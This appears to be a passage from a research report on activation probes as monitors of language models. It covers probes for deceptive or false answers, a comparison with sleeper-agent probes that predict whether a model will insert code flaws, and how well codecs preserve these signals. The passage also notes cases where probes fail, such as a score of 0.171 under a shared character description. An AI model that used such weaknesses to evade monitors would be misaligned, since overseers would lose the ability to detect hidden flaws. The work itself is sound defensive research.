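von Klinski and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. The resulting probe had an AUROC of at least 0.976 in all five of their tests on Llama. Other misleading patterns may remain. On Gemma 4, one of the older probes did almost perfectly on all three tests for known patterns but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description.

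### A concept that nobody planted

Natural signals, such as those for real security flaws in code, can be much weaker than the signal in sleeper agents. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of flaw and tested them on other types, using 147 pairs of a vulnerable function and its corrected version. Depending on the model, the probe gave the vulnerable function the higher risk score in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The sleeper-agent probes reached an AUROC of 99%, though their task was different: predicting whether the model would insert a flaw.

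Pairs like these are useful for testing codecs because the two functions are nearly identical apart from the flaw. With only 147 pairs, however, the share that the probe ranks correctly, 64%, has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 50% if a codec erased the signal, but not to measure a partial loss reliably. A codec could also halve every difference between the paired scores without changing which function scores higher. The share ranked correctly would then stay at 64%, while the restored share r would fall to 0.5.
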